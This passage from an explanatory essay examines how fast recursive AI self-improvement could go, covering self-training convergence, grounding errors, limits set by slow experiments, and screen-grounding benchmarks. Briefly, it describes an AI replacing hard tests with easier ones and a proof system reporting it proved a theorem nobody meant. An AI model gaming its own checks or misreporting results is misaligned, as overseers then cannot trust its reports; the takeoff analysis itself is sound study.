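This goes to zero, so the loop removes the initial error completely. If the shares shrink too fast, some of the error remains. With *a*<sub>t</sub> = 1/(*t* + 2)², the shares are ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and they add up to only about 0.64. The factors ¾, 8/9, 15/16 and so on multiply to (*t* + 2)/(2(*t* + 1)), which approaches ½, so half of the initial error is never removed.

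| Rounds completed | Error left with a steady 10% from outside | Error left with shares 1/(*t* + 2) | Error left with shares 1/(*t* + 2)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 35% | 9% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 1% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 0.1% | 50.05% |

This result weakens a common worry that self-training must fail once AI-written text makes up nearly all of the training data. In this model, the loop needs no minimum share of outside data. However, the amount of outside data can grow even as its share shrinks. When samples are limited, Zenil and colleagues show that the loop still reaches *P* if the shares add up to infinity and the number of outside examples per round (the share times the sample size) grows without limit. For example, the shares 1/(*t* + 2) work if round *t* uses (*t* + 2)² examples. The 99th round then has 10,000 examples, about 100 of them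 from outside.

Zenil and colleagues ask whether the error eventually disappears, but a fast takeoff also requires it to shrink quickly. If outside data makes up 1/(*t* + 2) of the data in round *t*, the loop needs 99 rounds to cut the error to 1% of its initial size. That takes about three months if a round takes a day, and more than eight years if a round takes a month. If half of every round's data came from outside, seven rounds would be enough.

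The model also cannot produce an intelligence explosion, because *P* is fixed and progress stops once the system matches it. The equations describe how a loop can avoid drifting from the truth, which a takeoff would need, but not how each generation could become better at research than the last.

### When the outside data describe the wrong thing

The mixture model assumes that the outside data describe the right thing. Zenil and colleagues don't discuss grounding errors, so the rest of this paragraph is an inference from their equations. If the data describe something else, with probabilities *P*′, then *P*′ replaces *P* in every line of the calculation, and the loop still converges, but on the wrong target.

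Suppose a training method succeeds in 30% of runs, and a system starts with an estimate of 70%. Because of a labelling mistake, the log it learns from holds the results of a different method, which succeeds in 50% of runs. With the shares 1/(*t* + 2), the system's estimate moves steadily towards 50%. An observer would see the estimate settle and fit the data increasingly well, just as it would if the log were correct. If only one run in ten is mislabelled, the estimate settles at 32%. More rounds don't shrink this two-point error, because new data from the same log contain the same mistake.

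A grounding error does less lasting damage if somebody soon fixes it and enough correct data follows. With the shares 1/(*t* + 2), the estimate is a running average that counts every round's data equally, so one bad batch makes up about 1% of it after 100 rounds and less later. With the shares 1/(*t* + 2)², a bad batch in the first round makes up a sixth of the estimate permanently.

The system can't find a persistent labelling mistake by comparing its estimate with the mislabelled log. It needs a source that doesn't share the mistake, such as a fresh run of the method, and it must identify that run correctly.

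### Games, proofs and timed code

Not all outside correction comes as training data. A proof checker can reject a proof without adding a single example to the training set. Zenil and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of loop by what decides whether a change is an improvement:

- In a closed loop, the current model generates the examples and the successor learns to match them.
- In an externally evaluated loop, the model may generate nearly everything, but a rule, a test or a measurement decides what succeeds.
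- In a mechanism-seeking loop, the system builds an explicit hypothesis, such as a program or an equation, works out consequences that it didn't copy from its data, and tests them.

The outside correction a self-improving system needs doesn't have to come from a person. A chess program can learn entirely from games against itself because the rules, which it can't change, determine who won. A theorem-proving system can invent both its conjectures and its proofs because the checker rejects an invalid step however confident the system is. A system that rewrites its own code to run faster can time the result. In each case, the share of human-made data can fall to zero and the system's errors can still be corrected.

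Grounding errors can still occur in these loops, though in fewer places. Zenil and colleagues warn that a proof system can formalise the wrong specification. The checker then correctly accepts a proof of a statement nobody meant, and the system may report that it has proved the intended theorem.

They also compared the loops in a small experiment. A program had to find 48 hidden rules, each generating a sequence of zeros and ones. It started with eight digits of each sequence and got one more in each of 14 cycles. In the closed version, the program supplied the extra digit itself, using its current leading rule. In a second version, it received the true digit at a random position. In a third, it received the true digit at the position where the predictions of its leading candidate rules differed most.

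The closed version ended with 54% accuracy on later digits, where guessing would give about 50%, and found one of the 48 rules. Supplying true digits at random positions raised accuracy to 99% and the number of rules found to 42. The version that chose the positions itself found all 48. In every version, the favoured rule always agreed with every digit the program had accepted, so this agreement could not be used to tell which versions were improving.

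The experiment was a favourable case for outside correction because the digits used to correct the program were always accurate and from the right sequence, and the list of rules it searched included the right one. It doesn't show how well correction works when measurements are noisy or someone has mixed up the samples.

A company might try to avoid expensive tests by letting one AI judge another. This helps only if the two make different mistakes. Zenil and colleagues had 26 versions of language models from five families predict digits in sequences generated by simple rules. They then isolated the part of each model's predictions that no weighting of the rules could explain. These parts were more correlated within a family (0.47) than between families (0.29). They call this finding exploratory because they chose the test after an earlier one had found no difference between families. If it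 holds up, a judge from another family would be somewhat more independent than one from the same family, but not fully independent.

### Why open-ended science is harder

In chess, the definition of winning stays the same however good the player becomes. A scientist studying an unfamiliar process has no such fixed standard and has to decide what to measure, which instruments to build, and whether a pattern is real or comes from the instrument. An AI that does this work has to help design the tests that could prove it wrong.

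The system could then fool itself by choosing experiments that can't contradict the theory it favours, or by replacing a hard test with an easier one. Zenil and colleagues think that tests may change as the system improves, but that any change must face a check that the system isn't rewriting at the same time. They expect such checks to become harder as the system improves, possibly harder than coming up with new ideas.

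AI research seems to fall between chess and open-ended science. It has some fixed measures, such as running times and benchmark scores, but none for research ability, which a self-improvement loop has to select for. Customers' choices may supply part of the missing signal, but customers reward useful products rather than research ability itself.

Greater ability could also make correction easier to get. In the experiment with hidden rules, the program that chose its own positions took about 5.0 cycles on average to find a rule, compared with 7.3 with random positions (counting each failure as 15 cycles). A more capable AI might design experiments that settle a question with fewer measurements, and use the results to become more capable. Zenil and colleagues consider this a plausible source of the feedback that Good's argument depends on.

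Their conclusion is therefore weaker than their subtitle, which calls self-improvement and the singularity "Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis". They give no date or probability for a takeoff, and they don't claim that every system that trains on its own output collapses. By symbolic model synthesis they mean building explicit models and testing them. For example, a system that sees 2, 4, 6, 8 might propose the rule "list the even numbers", predict 10, and check that prediction. A neural network that reliably does this meets their requirement, even without a separate symbolic part. They also say that frontier developers already combine neural networks with this kind of method, so systems including Fable and Astra are no longer purely statistical.

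The argument rules out an explosion from pure self-imitation, but AI companies don't rely on self-imitation alone. They run code, score models on tests and use proof checkers. When a system improves itself using such checks, the open questions are how good the checks are and how long they take.

### Whether thinking can replace observation

If outside correction is slow, a very intelligent system might try to manage with less of it by thinking harder about the data it has. A theorem called the data-processing inequality sets a limit on this. Let *M* be some unknown fact about the world, *D* the observations, *B* the background knowledge and *Y* whatever the system concludes from them. Then

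I(*M*; *Y*) ≤ I(*M*; *D*, *B*)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another, in bits. In plain words, processing data can't add information about the world that the data and background knowledge didn't contain. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023) gives a simple example. Someone has three siblings and tells you that the first is male and the second female. No amount of intelligence will reveal the sex of the third.

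But the limit may be far above what anyone has extracted so far. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a list of zeros containing a single 1. If the list has eight entries, the position of the 1 carries three bits of information. A reader with time to check only four entries gets two bits on average, while a faster reader can get all three. More computing power can likewise help a system extract more from the same data, until it has all the information they contain.

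In another of their experiments, searching more rules made the same data more useful but couldn't always settle which rule was true. The first 16 digits of each hidden sequence stayed fixed while a program searched through a growing set of possible rules. With the largest set, averaging the predictions of all the rules that fitted gave 75% accuracy on the next 64 digits. A small neural network trained only to predict the 16 digits reached 54%. But no method identified more than 18 of the 48 true rules, because several rules often fitted the same digits.

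#### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people badly underestimate how much information data contain. His short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is set on an Earth where the average person is as clever as someone with an IQ of 140 is here. The stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second, and stop after 4.2 million bits. Scientists study the message for ten years and reach two main theories, one of which is that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space. More pictures arrive at ten-year intervals and support this theory, and the scientists infer much of the physics of that space. The humans, who stand for an AI, are living in a simulation run by rather dim aliens. They eventually outwit the aliens, after half a billion years in their own time and three days in the aliens' time.

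Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He says an ideal reasoner with a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, perhaps not as its leading theory but as "a hypothesis under direct consideration". He accepts that, on average, one more bit can't eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But at that rate, thirty well-chosen bits could pick out one hypothesis from a billion, and a picture has millions of bits.

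The humans in the story also need new observations, even though their intelligence lets them do a great deal with each one. Yudkowsky doesn't draw attention to this. After years of work on the first picture, they still can't tell which of the two theories is right until the first 128 bits of the second picture settle it. The third picture then forces a major revision of that theory. Near the end, the humans also read the aliens' physics papers and send instructions to the aliens' laboratories.

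titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, examined the apple claim in 2023. titotal took it to mean that an AI with no other information would rank Newton's law of gravity near the top after three frames, and would give general relativity a fairly high probability after one frame each of an apple and some grass. titotal accepts that the first few frames would reveal a lot, perhaps including that the apple is a solid object in three-dimensional space. After that, each frame would add less. Once 20 frames have shown a steady acceleration, the 21st says little that is new.

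Under Newton's law masses attract each other, but the video shows two apples falling side by side, not towards each other. If each has a mass of 0.1 kg and they are half a metre apart, the pull between them is less than three trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes an apple several billion times as hard. titotal calculates that in ten seconds the apples would move towards each other by about the width of an atom. An error in working out the acceleration makes this figure about ten times too small, but the corrected distance, about a millionth of a millimetre, is still far too small for a webcam to detect.

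Many other explanations fit the same frames. The ground might push or pull on everything equally, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. To attribute the fall to the attraction between masses, the AI would have to suppose that something out of view is some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. Henry Cavendish needed large lead balls, a delicate balance and a case to keep out the wind to measure that attraction in a laboratory. titotal concludes that an AI could discover the laws of physics from the same information much faster than people did, but would still need the experiments.

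titotal then reveals that the two pictures in the post are computer graphics, and that the code behind them contains neither Newton's law nor general relativity. An AI that took them for photographs and drew conclusions about real apples would be making a grounding error, though titotal doesn't use the term. Nothing in the pictures need expose the mistake, however carefully the AI studies them.

#### Replies to titotal

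In the comments on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, one reader objected that apples and grass couldn't exist in a purely Newtonian world because they depend on chemistry and nuclear reactions, so an AI could ask which simple laws would allow them to exist. titotal answered that the apple and grass in the post existed without chemistry or nuclear reactions. This answer works for an AI that can't tell whether a picture is a photograph, but it is weaker for one that has other reasons to trust its camera. An AI with those reasons, however, has more information than three frames.

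Another reader disputed that general relativity needs special evidence to compete with Newton's theory. The reader argued that both predict nearly the same force between apples, and that a mind used to the mathematics of curved space might find relativity just as simple. titotal replied that Newton's law takes fewer symbols and is easier to compute, and the reader answered that ease of computing is a poor guide to which laws are true. The reader may well be right about that, but the objection assumes the AI has already found the law of attraction between masses, and titotal's main argument is that the frames don't reveal it.

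Yudkowsky's *Einstein's Speed* anticipates one kind of doubt. It imagines an Earth where physicists reach general relativity only after making many separate corrections to older theories. They insist that not even a perfect reasoner could have found it from the orbit of Mercury alone, because too many other theories would fit. In our world, Einstein needed far fewer experiments than they did. The comparison is a fair warning against assuming that a discovery required all the evidence people used to reach it. But Einstein had much more than three frames to work from, including Newton's mechanics, the theory of electromagnetism and centuries of astronomical records.

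Part of the disagreement is about what the AI is supposed to achieve. Yudkowsky claims that it would have the right theory on its list, and titotal denies that it could tell that the theory was right, so they could both be right. Having the right theory on the list would help with takeoff because the AI would know what to test, but an AI that builds machines or trains successors also has to know which theory to rely on.

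titotal acknowledges that no real AI would be as short of data as the one with the webcam. Today's models learn from libraries full of other people's experiments, and there may be many discoveries in that material that no one has put together. An AI could make those discoveries by thinking alone. Whether a new training method works on a model larger than any yet built is a different matter. Smaller runs and existing theory may allow a good prediction, but if several predictions fit everything known so far, someone or something has to do the larger run.

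## How slow steps in the real world affect the speed of takeoff

If a self-improvement loop includes an experiment or a large training run, each pass through the loop takes at least as long as that step. This rules out some kinds of explosive growth, as Ord showed in August 2026, but it doesn't rule out every fast takeoff.

### Generation time and the shape of growth

Economists often describe the feedback from AI into AI research with the equation

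d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>r</sup>

where *A* is the AI's capability, d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which it rises, and *k* and *r* are constants. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential, so *A* doubles at regular intervals. If *r* is greater than 1, the curve has a vertical asymptote, a date before which *A* passes every finite level. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, but the equation could still describe much of the rise before something stops it.

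With this equation, all growth faster than exponential has a vertical asymptote, but some other equations allow such growth without one. If d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, for example, the logarithm of *A* grows exponentially, so *A* eventually overtakes every exponential curve but is still finite on every date. As long as capability rises smoothly, only a narrow range of equations produces faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote.

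In practice, capability rises in steps, because a company has to build a model before the model can help with the next one. Ord takes the term "generation time" from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If *T*<sub>n</sub> is the generation time of the *n*th trip around the loop, *A*<sub>n</sub> is the capability after *n* trips, and *f*(*A*) is the gain from a trip that starts at capability *A*, then

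*A*<sub>n+1</sub> = *A*<sub>n</sub> + *f*(*A*<sub>n</sub>)

and the *n*th trip ends at time

*t*<sub>n</sub> = *T*<sub>1</sub> + *T*<sub>2</sub> + … + *T*<sub>n</sub>

Suppose *f*(*A*) = *A*² and capability starts at 1. If capability grows continuously, so that d*A*/d*t* = *A*², it reaches a vertical asymptote after one unit of time. If it instead grows in steps that each add *A*², it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If each step takes a month, capability rises more than three-million-fold in five months, but there is no asymptote, because only a finite number of steps fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount.

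Ord proves that growth in steps has an asymptote exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains add up to infinity.

Infinitely many trips therefore have to fit into a finite time, so the time per trip has to fall rapidly towards zero. If the *n*th trip takes 1/*n* months, the fall is too slow, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit. If it takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> months, the fall is just fast enough to keep the total finite. Bigger gains per trip can't make up for trips that don't shorten fast enough.

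Ord compares two loops to show how sharp this boundary is. In the first loop, the *n*th trip takes 1/*n* as long as the initial one and multiplies *A* by 2<sup>A</sup>, but *A* has no asymptote. The second loop does have an asymptote, although its *n*th trip takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> as long as the initial one and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. Even so, the second loop is much slower for years. If *A* starts at 1 and the initial trip takes a month in both loops, *A* reaches a 620-digit number in the first loop in just over two months. By then, *A* is about 3 in the second loop, and the asymptote is still more than eight years away. A takeoff within months or a few years therefore doesn't require an asymptote, and a loop that has one may take longer.

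Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation time, the time one loop of self-improvement takes, can get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The shortest loops improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so their gains would probably run out quickly if nothing else improved.

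Ord finds it plausible that AI capability will at first grow exponentially at the pace of human research, then faster than exponentially while AI takes over the work and the time between generations falls. Once that time can fall no further, growth will be exponential again, at a much higher rate, until capability levels off. This assumes that each generation multiplies capability by about the same factor.

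How much a fixed step matters depends on its length. In the earlier example, computers redesign themselves, and each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last. Ord traces this example to a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. The table shows this example with a step of fixed length added to every doubling.

| Doublings | Total gain in speed | Time with no fixed step | Time with a fixed month per doubling | Time with six fixed months per doubling |
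|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 24 months | 25 months | 30 months |
| 5 | 32 times | 46.5 months | 51.5 months | 76.5 months |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 48 months | 58 months | 108 months |
| 20 | about a million times | 48 months | 68 months | 168 months |

Either fixed step removes the asymptote. A millionfold gain takes less than six years with the one-month step and fourteen years with the six-month step. Ord adds that a tenfold speed-up of AI research, with no change in the shape of the curve, would produce a decade of progress each year and could be dangerous.

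### A step that nobody can hurry

Suppose one research cycle takes 100 days, of which 80 are computer work and 20 are a physical experiment, such as growing cells. If AI does the computer work 100 times faster, the cycle takes

80/100 + 20 = 20.8 days

This is only 4.8 times as fast as before. Even if the computer work took no time at all, the cycle would last 20 days, so no speed-up of the computer work can make it more than five times as fast. Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) states it as

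speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

where *p* is the share of the work that gets faster and *N* is how many times faster it gets. However large *N* is, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*), which is 5 when *p* is 0.8.

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, apply the same reasoning to a hypothetical three-year project. It has 24 months of cognitive work, nine months of laboratory work that automation could speed up, and three months of biological processes that cannot be sped up. If advanced AI does the cognitive work 100 times faster and the laboratory work 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, a tenth of the original time, and the three fixed months rise from 8% of the total to 83%. The speed-ups come from the upper range of published results, and seven of the eight senior researchers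 Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted thought the figure for carrying out experiments was too high. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time. Another had to wait three months to see the effect of an intervention.

Running many experiments side by side produces more results, but none of them arrive sooner. Fifty cell cultures grown in parallel take 20 days, the same as one. This lets a laboratory test fifty independent ideas at once, but it helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

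An experiment that can't be shortened keeps progress from accelerating in the long run only if the gain per cycle also stops growing. Suppose each cycle makes the system 10% better at research. With 100-day cycles, it improves by about 42% a year, and with 20.8-day cycles, it becomes more than five times as good in a year. The second rate is much faster but still constant. If more capable systems also gain more from each cycle, growth can keep accelerating even though every cycle includes the same 20-day experiment.

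### Waiting for an experiment and testing the wrong thing

When people complain that AI is cut off from the real world, they may mean that AI has to wait for experiments or that it misidentifies what the experiments are about. As with the checkpoint, fixing one problem doesn't fix the other.

The costs of the two problems also behave differently. Suppose a share *q* of experiments concern the wrong thing, the laboratory discovers this when each experiment ends, and it then repeats the work. Every result needs one run, a share *q* of cases need a second, a share *q*² need a third, and so on. If the errors are independent, the expected number of runs is

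1 + *q* + *q*² + *q*³ + … = 1/(1 − *q*)

With *q* = 0.2, this is 1.25, so the laboratory needs 25% more runs. On average, the experimental part of the cycle grows from 20 to 25 days, and the whole cycle from 20.8 to 25.8. Better identification could recover those five days but not the other 20. Errors that people notice would have to be extremely common to slow research as much as the experiment itself can. The laboratory would need ten times as many runs only if nine experiments in ten concerned the wrong thing.

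When experiments are slow, each error wastes more time, so it can be worth slowing down to check. If an experiment takes 20 days and has a 20% error rate, each correct result takes 25 days on average. If one extra day of checking cuts the error rate to 2%, that average falls to about 21.4 days.

Unnoticed errors cost more because later work builds on them. Suppose nobody discovers a mistake until *m* further cycles have relied on it, and all of that work then has to be done again. The expected number of cycles per sound result becomes

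1 + (1 + *m*) × *q*/(1 − *q*)

With *q* = 0.2 and *m* = 5, this is 2.5, twice as many as when the laboratory notices each error at once. If nobody ever discovers the mistake, the calculation puts no limit on the amount of work lost. Real losses would often be smaller, since some of the later work may still be usable after the correction.

Working on many projects at once offers little protection against a mistake they all share. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) warns that every project in a research programme may look plausible while all of them rest on one mistaken assumption. DeBardeleben proposes reserving some laboratory capacity for experiments that could overturn the programme's guiding assumptions. This would slow the programme if the assumptions were right, but could save years if they were wrong.

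A model by Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives delay and lost work separate places in the mathematics. Whether small gains in AI research ability grow from one development cycle to the next depends on

*R* = *χa*/*σ*

Here *a* is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, *χ* is the share of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. Gains grow if *R* is greater than 1 and fade if it is less. The delay *τ* before an improvement benefits later research limits the pace of growth, though it doesn't appear in the formula. Gains can't grow at a rate above ln *R*/*τ*, however much research effort a company adds.

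For example, if *a*/*σ* is 1.8 and 80% of the benefit survives, *R* is 1.44. A small gain then takes at least 11 months to double if the delay is six months, and at least two months if the delay is one month. If only half of the benefit survives, *R* is 0.9 and the gain fades even if the delay is very short. Burtsev doesn't discuss grounding, but *χ* falls when AI-produced work fails evaluation or doesn't make it into the next system, so grounding errors that spoil experiments would presumably lower it too. On this reading, slow experiments affect the speed of a takeoff, while frequent errors could prevent the loop from amplifying its gains at all.

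The later part of a takeoff can be fast even if improvements take a long time to benefit further research. In Burtsev's most explosive scenario, this delay is six months, yet AI goes from a threshold for general intelligence to one for superintelligence in about five months. The research gains behind this jump have all built up before AI reaches the first threshold. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody has measured the strength of the feedback and Burtsev chose both thresholds.

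### Whether greater intelligence could speed up experiments

The calculations with a fixed step assume that a more capable system needs the same experiments as people do. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) suggests that an experiment may be slow only because nobody has thought of a quicker one. A system that studies chip manufacturing might not have to wait for a silicon crystal to grow if very small experiments could supply the same information. Advances in nanotechnology might shorten other processes.

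Loosemore concedes that shorter experiments run in parallel may not be able to replace some crucial experiments, and that nobody can fully tell in advance which ones. The main argument is that today's laboratories are short of good scientists, and it would be a strange coincidence if they had also reached the limit of how fast experiments can go. More scientists would probably find faster methods, and companies complain about the cost of research staff, not about how slow natural processes are.

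This is a good reason to expect some improvement, but it doesn't show how much. Companies' current complaints are also weak evidence of what would hold them back later. In the 100-day cycle, computer work takes 80% of the time, so a manager would reasonably want more staff. Once that work is 100 times faster, the experiment takes 96% of the time. For the whole cycle to become 100 times faster, the experiment would also have to shrink from 20 days to less than five hours. Loosemore suggests that AI with a thousand times human intelligence might fit a thousand years of science into one year, if the speed of experiments didn't become a significant factor. If a fifth of research time couldn't be shortened, the same work would still take at least 200 years.

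Simulation can also get around the limit by reducing the number of physical experiments, even if each one takes as long as before. Suppose a simulation lets the system skip the experiment in four cycles out of five. The average cycle then takes 0.8 + 20/5 = 4.8 days, about 21 times as fast as the original. This exceeds the supposed maximum of five because that maximum assumes every cycle needs its own experiment.

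However, people have to know that the simulation is accurate. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, says that a validated simulation can rule out many candidates before anyone tests them in a laboratory, but its predictions depend on measurements of the real world. The more a new material differs from those already measured, the less reason there is to trust the simulation. A system that reports a simulated result as a fact about the real material may also be making a grounding error. The measurements a simulation needs can be hard to get, because some observations, such as those of rare events, can't be repeated on demand.

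### Which limits remain inside a computer

A self-improvement loop that runs wholly on computers avoids delays from growing cells and errors from mislabeled samples. This allows very fast progress in some fields. In the degree–diameter problem, for example, mathematicians seek the largest network in which each point has a limited number of links and any two points are within a given number of steps. A program can check a proposed network exactly. DeBardeleben counted 192 new records between January and 7 October 2026, affecting 80 of the 126 cases in a public table. The rise coincided with the arrival of AI-assisted methods, but the table's history is incomplete and doesn't prove that AI caused it.

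AI research has no equally quick and exact test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model. If an agent can write the code for a change in minutes but needs 20 days of training to test it, the same arithmetic applies as in the laboratory. However, better algorithms can speed up training, but not cell division. Ord considers the possibility that each AI system speeds up the training of the next, which would reduce generation time, but expects training time to reach a minimum eventually.

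Computing power can also run short. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a loop may need more of it for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training successors, and that having too little for any one of these can hold up the others. They cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. A software intelligence explosion would have to get around the shortage mainly through greater efficiency. Good data and human researchers can run short too.

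Cunningham and colleagues also estimate roughly that each additional point on a general index of AI capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive after the index rose 16 points, which works out at about 9% per point. The reported fourfold gain is probably too high. But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research, so the latest gains per point may be larger.

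In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert uses limits of this kind to argue against a fast takeoff. He accepts that AI is becoming central to AI development but expects friction to make progress look closer to linear than exponential. Agents are good at improving a single measure, such as how well a model predicts test data, but a better score doesn't necessarily make the model more useful or better at building its successor. The best researchers have to make many ideas work together without harming the model's existing abilities.

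Lambert also thinks adding agents brings diminishing returns, because similar models tend to propose similar solutions and somebody has to give them useful work. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 tasks a day. The final limits are the best researchers' intuition and the time experiments take. Company leaders also have to decide which projects get expensive computing time, though Lambert considers this a smaller obstacle.

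All of these limits can apply to a loop that runs entirely on computers, but they don't establish that growth will be close to linear. In Burtsev's model, with *a*/*σ* at 1.8, a loop could lose 40% of its potential benefit and still amplify its gains. Lambert gives experience and examples but doesn't measure the losses. The need for human direction may also weaken as AI takes over more of the work. Greater autonomy seems less likely to solve the problem of misleading scores, since a fully automated loop could optimize for the wrong measure faster than a supervised one.

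Even a successful software loop might not speed up everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones, especially if work on algorithms and mathematics can be checked quickly and other work can't. AI might then become far better at designing AI within months, while any drug it designs would still have to go through human trials.

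## Controlled tests of whether grounding errors shrink with scale

How much grounding errors could limit a takeoff depends on how often AI systems make them and whether larger systems make fewer. The best measurements come from screen grounding, in which a model must find the place on a screenshot that an instruction refers to.

Screen grounding is only a stand-in for AI research, where agents mostly type commands. But both tasks require a system to match a description to one of many similar objects, and researchers can count the mistakes in a screen test.

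### From the first results to the frontier

In a typical test, a model receives a screenshot and an instruction, such as "review the invoice details", and returns the coordinates of a click. Someone has already drawn a box around the right button, and any click outside it counts as an error.

The benchmark ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 targets in high-resolution screenshots of professional software, where a button may fill a tiny part of the screen. When the benchmark was released in early 2025, the best model tested hit 18.9% of the targets. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best published score has since reached 80.5%.

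OSWorld tests whether an agent can complete whole tasks on a real operating system using screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and a program checks the result. In 2024 the best agent completed about 12% of the tasks. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 85.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 78.7%, according to the companies' own documents, collected by R&D World (2026). Both scores are above the 72.4% that gentic.news' *Claude Computer Use* gives for human experts. The 2026 scores are for a corrected version of the benchmark, OSWorld-Verified, so the comparison with 2024 is rough.

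Developers have now moved on to OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 much longer tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists an early result of 46.7% for GPT-5.5, counting partial credit and allowing 150 steps per task. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results with up to 500 steps per task. The model earned 77.9% of the available credit but passed every checkpoint in only 41.7% of the tasks. Under the same conditions, the older Fable 5 earned 72.9% of the credit and fully passed 36.1% of the tasks.

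These scores depend on much more than grounding. In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge label the failures of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, on OSWorld, with several labels allowed per task. The judge found misunderstandings of the goal or the next step at a rate of 82.6%, and grounding errors at 27.5%. Choi and colleagues count a grounding error only if the agent aims for the right element and misses. If it aims for the wrong element, they label the mistake as a misunderstood goal or a misread screen. Some of those mistakes would be grounding errors in the broader sense used here, so 27.5% is probably too low. The rate also varies with the kind of screen, and was 70.0% on WebForge, a test with crowded web pages.

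### Size, training and extra computing

Newer frontier models are often larger, but their developers have usually also trained them on more screenshots and let them use more compute on each answer. We therefore can't tell from rising scores alone which change caused the improvement.

*ScaleDiag* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of model size, which is usually measured by the number of parameters, or weights. It tests three models from one family, Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

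| Parameters | ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy | On text targets | On icons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 49.7% | 64.8% | 25.3% |
| 9 billion | 60.7% | 74.5% | 38.2% |
| 27 billion | 70.1% | 82.4% | 50.2% |

Errors fell from 50.3% to 29.9% as model size grew almost sevenfold, a relative drop of about 17% per doubling. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but if this one continued, a model would have to be about 700 times as large as the largest of the three to reach a 5% error rate. Between the smallest model and the largest, errors on text halved, while errors on icons fell by only a third.

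Model size made no difference when the instruction left out the information needed to identify the target. Liu and colleagues replaced each instruction with a request to click "the correct interactive UI element", and every model's score fell to between 4% and 6%. A larger model would presumably do no better at choosing "the old checkpoint" if nothing in its instructions or files showed which one the engineer meant.

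Training can raise a model's score without changing its size. Wang and colleagues list published ScreenSpot-Pro results for three models with 7 billion parameters, each of which builds on the one before. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL scored 27.6%. ByteDance trained it further on screens, tutorials and recorded actions to make UI-TARS-1.5, which scored 42.0%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate clicks then produced GTA1, which scored 50.1%. In Liu and colleagues' tests, MAI-UI, a specialised model with 8 billion parameters, scored 62.9%, compared with 57.8% for a general model four times its size, although the larger model scored higher on another benchmark.

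A model can also use more computation when it answers, for example by zooming in. Liu and colleagues cropped screenshots around the target, which a real agent couldn't do without already knowing roughly where the target was. A suitable crop corrected 24.1% of the errors and turned 1.3% of the correct clicks into errors. Zooming in further eventually reduced accuracy because it cut away surroundings that the model needed. Once the target filled more than about 5% of the picture, accuracy was lower than on the full screen.

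Another way is to try several times. When four models each clicked eight times per target, at least one click was right 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points more often than the model's usual single answer. But picking the click closest to all the others changed accuracy by only −1.4 to +0.3 points. The right click often appeared only once or twice in eight, so choosing by agreement favoured a wrong one. A self-improvement loop has a similar problem when it produces a better successor but has no way to identify it among the candidates.

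Tools seem to help more than extra thought alone. In a test on specialised charts in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model answered 29.6% of questions correctly when it could only look and think, and 83.0% when it could also crop and analyse the image with code. With tools it scored higher at the same or lower cost. Chart reading and clicking a button both require the model to find a small detail in a large picture, though they are different tasks.

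Together, these results suggest that grounding errors will keep falling even without ever larger models. That favours a fast takeoff, since better training and tools can arrive sooner than the chips and power that much larger models need.

### What the wrong clicks hit

Accuracy doesn't measure how much harm an error does. If an agent clicks an empty part of the screen, often nothing happens, but if it clicks "Pay now" instead of "Review details", it may send money.

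Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ConClick*, studied where wrong clicks land, using 161,640 clicks from ten models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets. Depending on the dataset, between 74% and 88% of the wrong clicks hit another element, such as a button or an icon. Random clicks would typically have hit one between 23% and 39% of the time. So the models mostly missed because they chose the wrong element, rather than because they aimed poorly.

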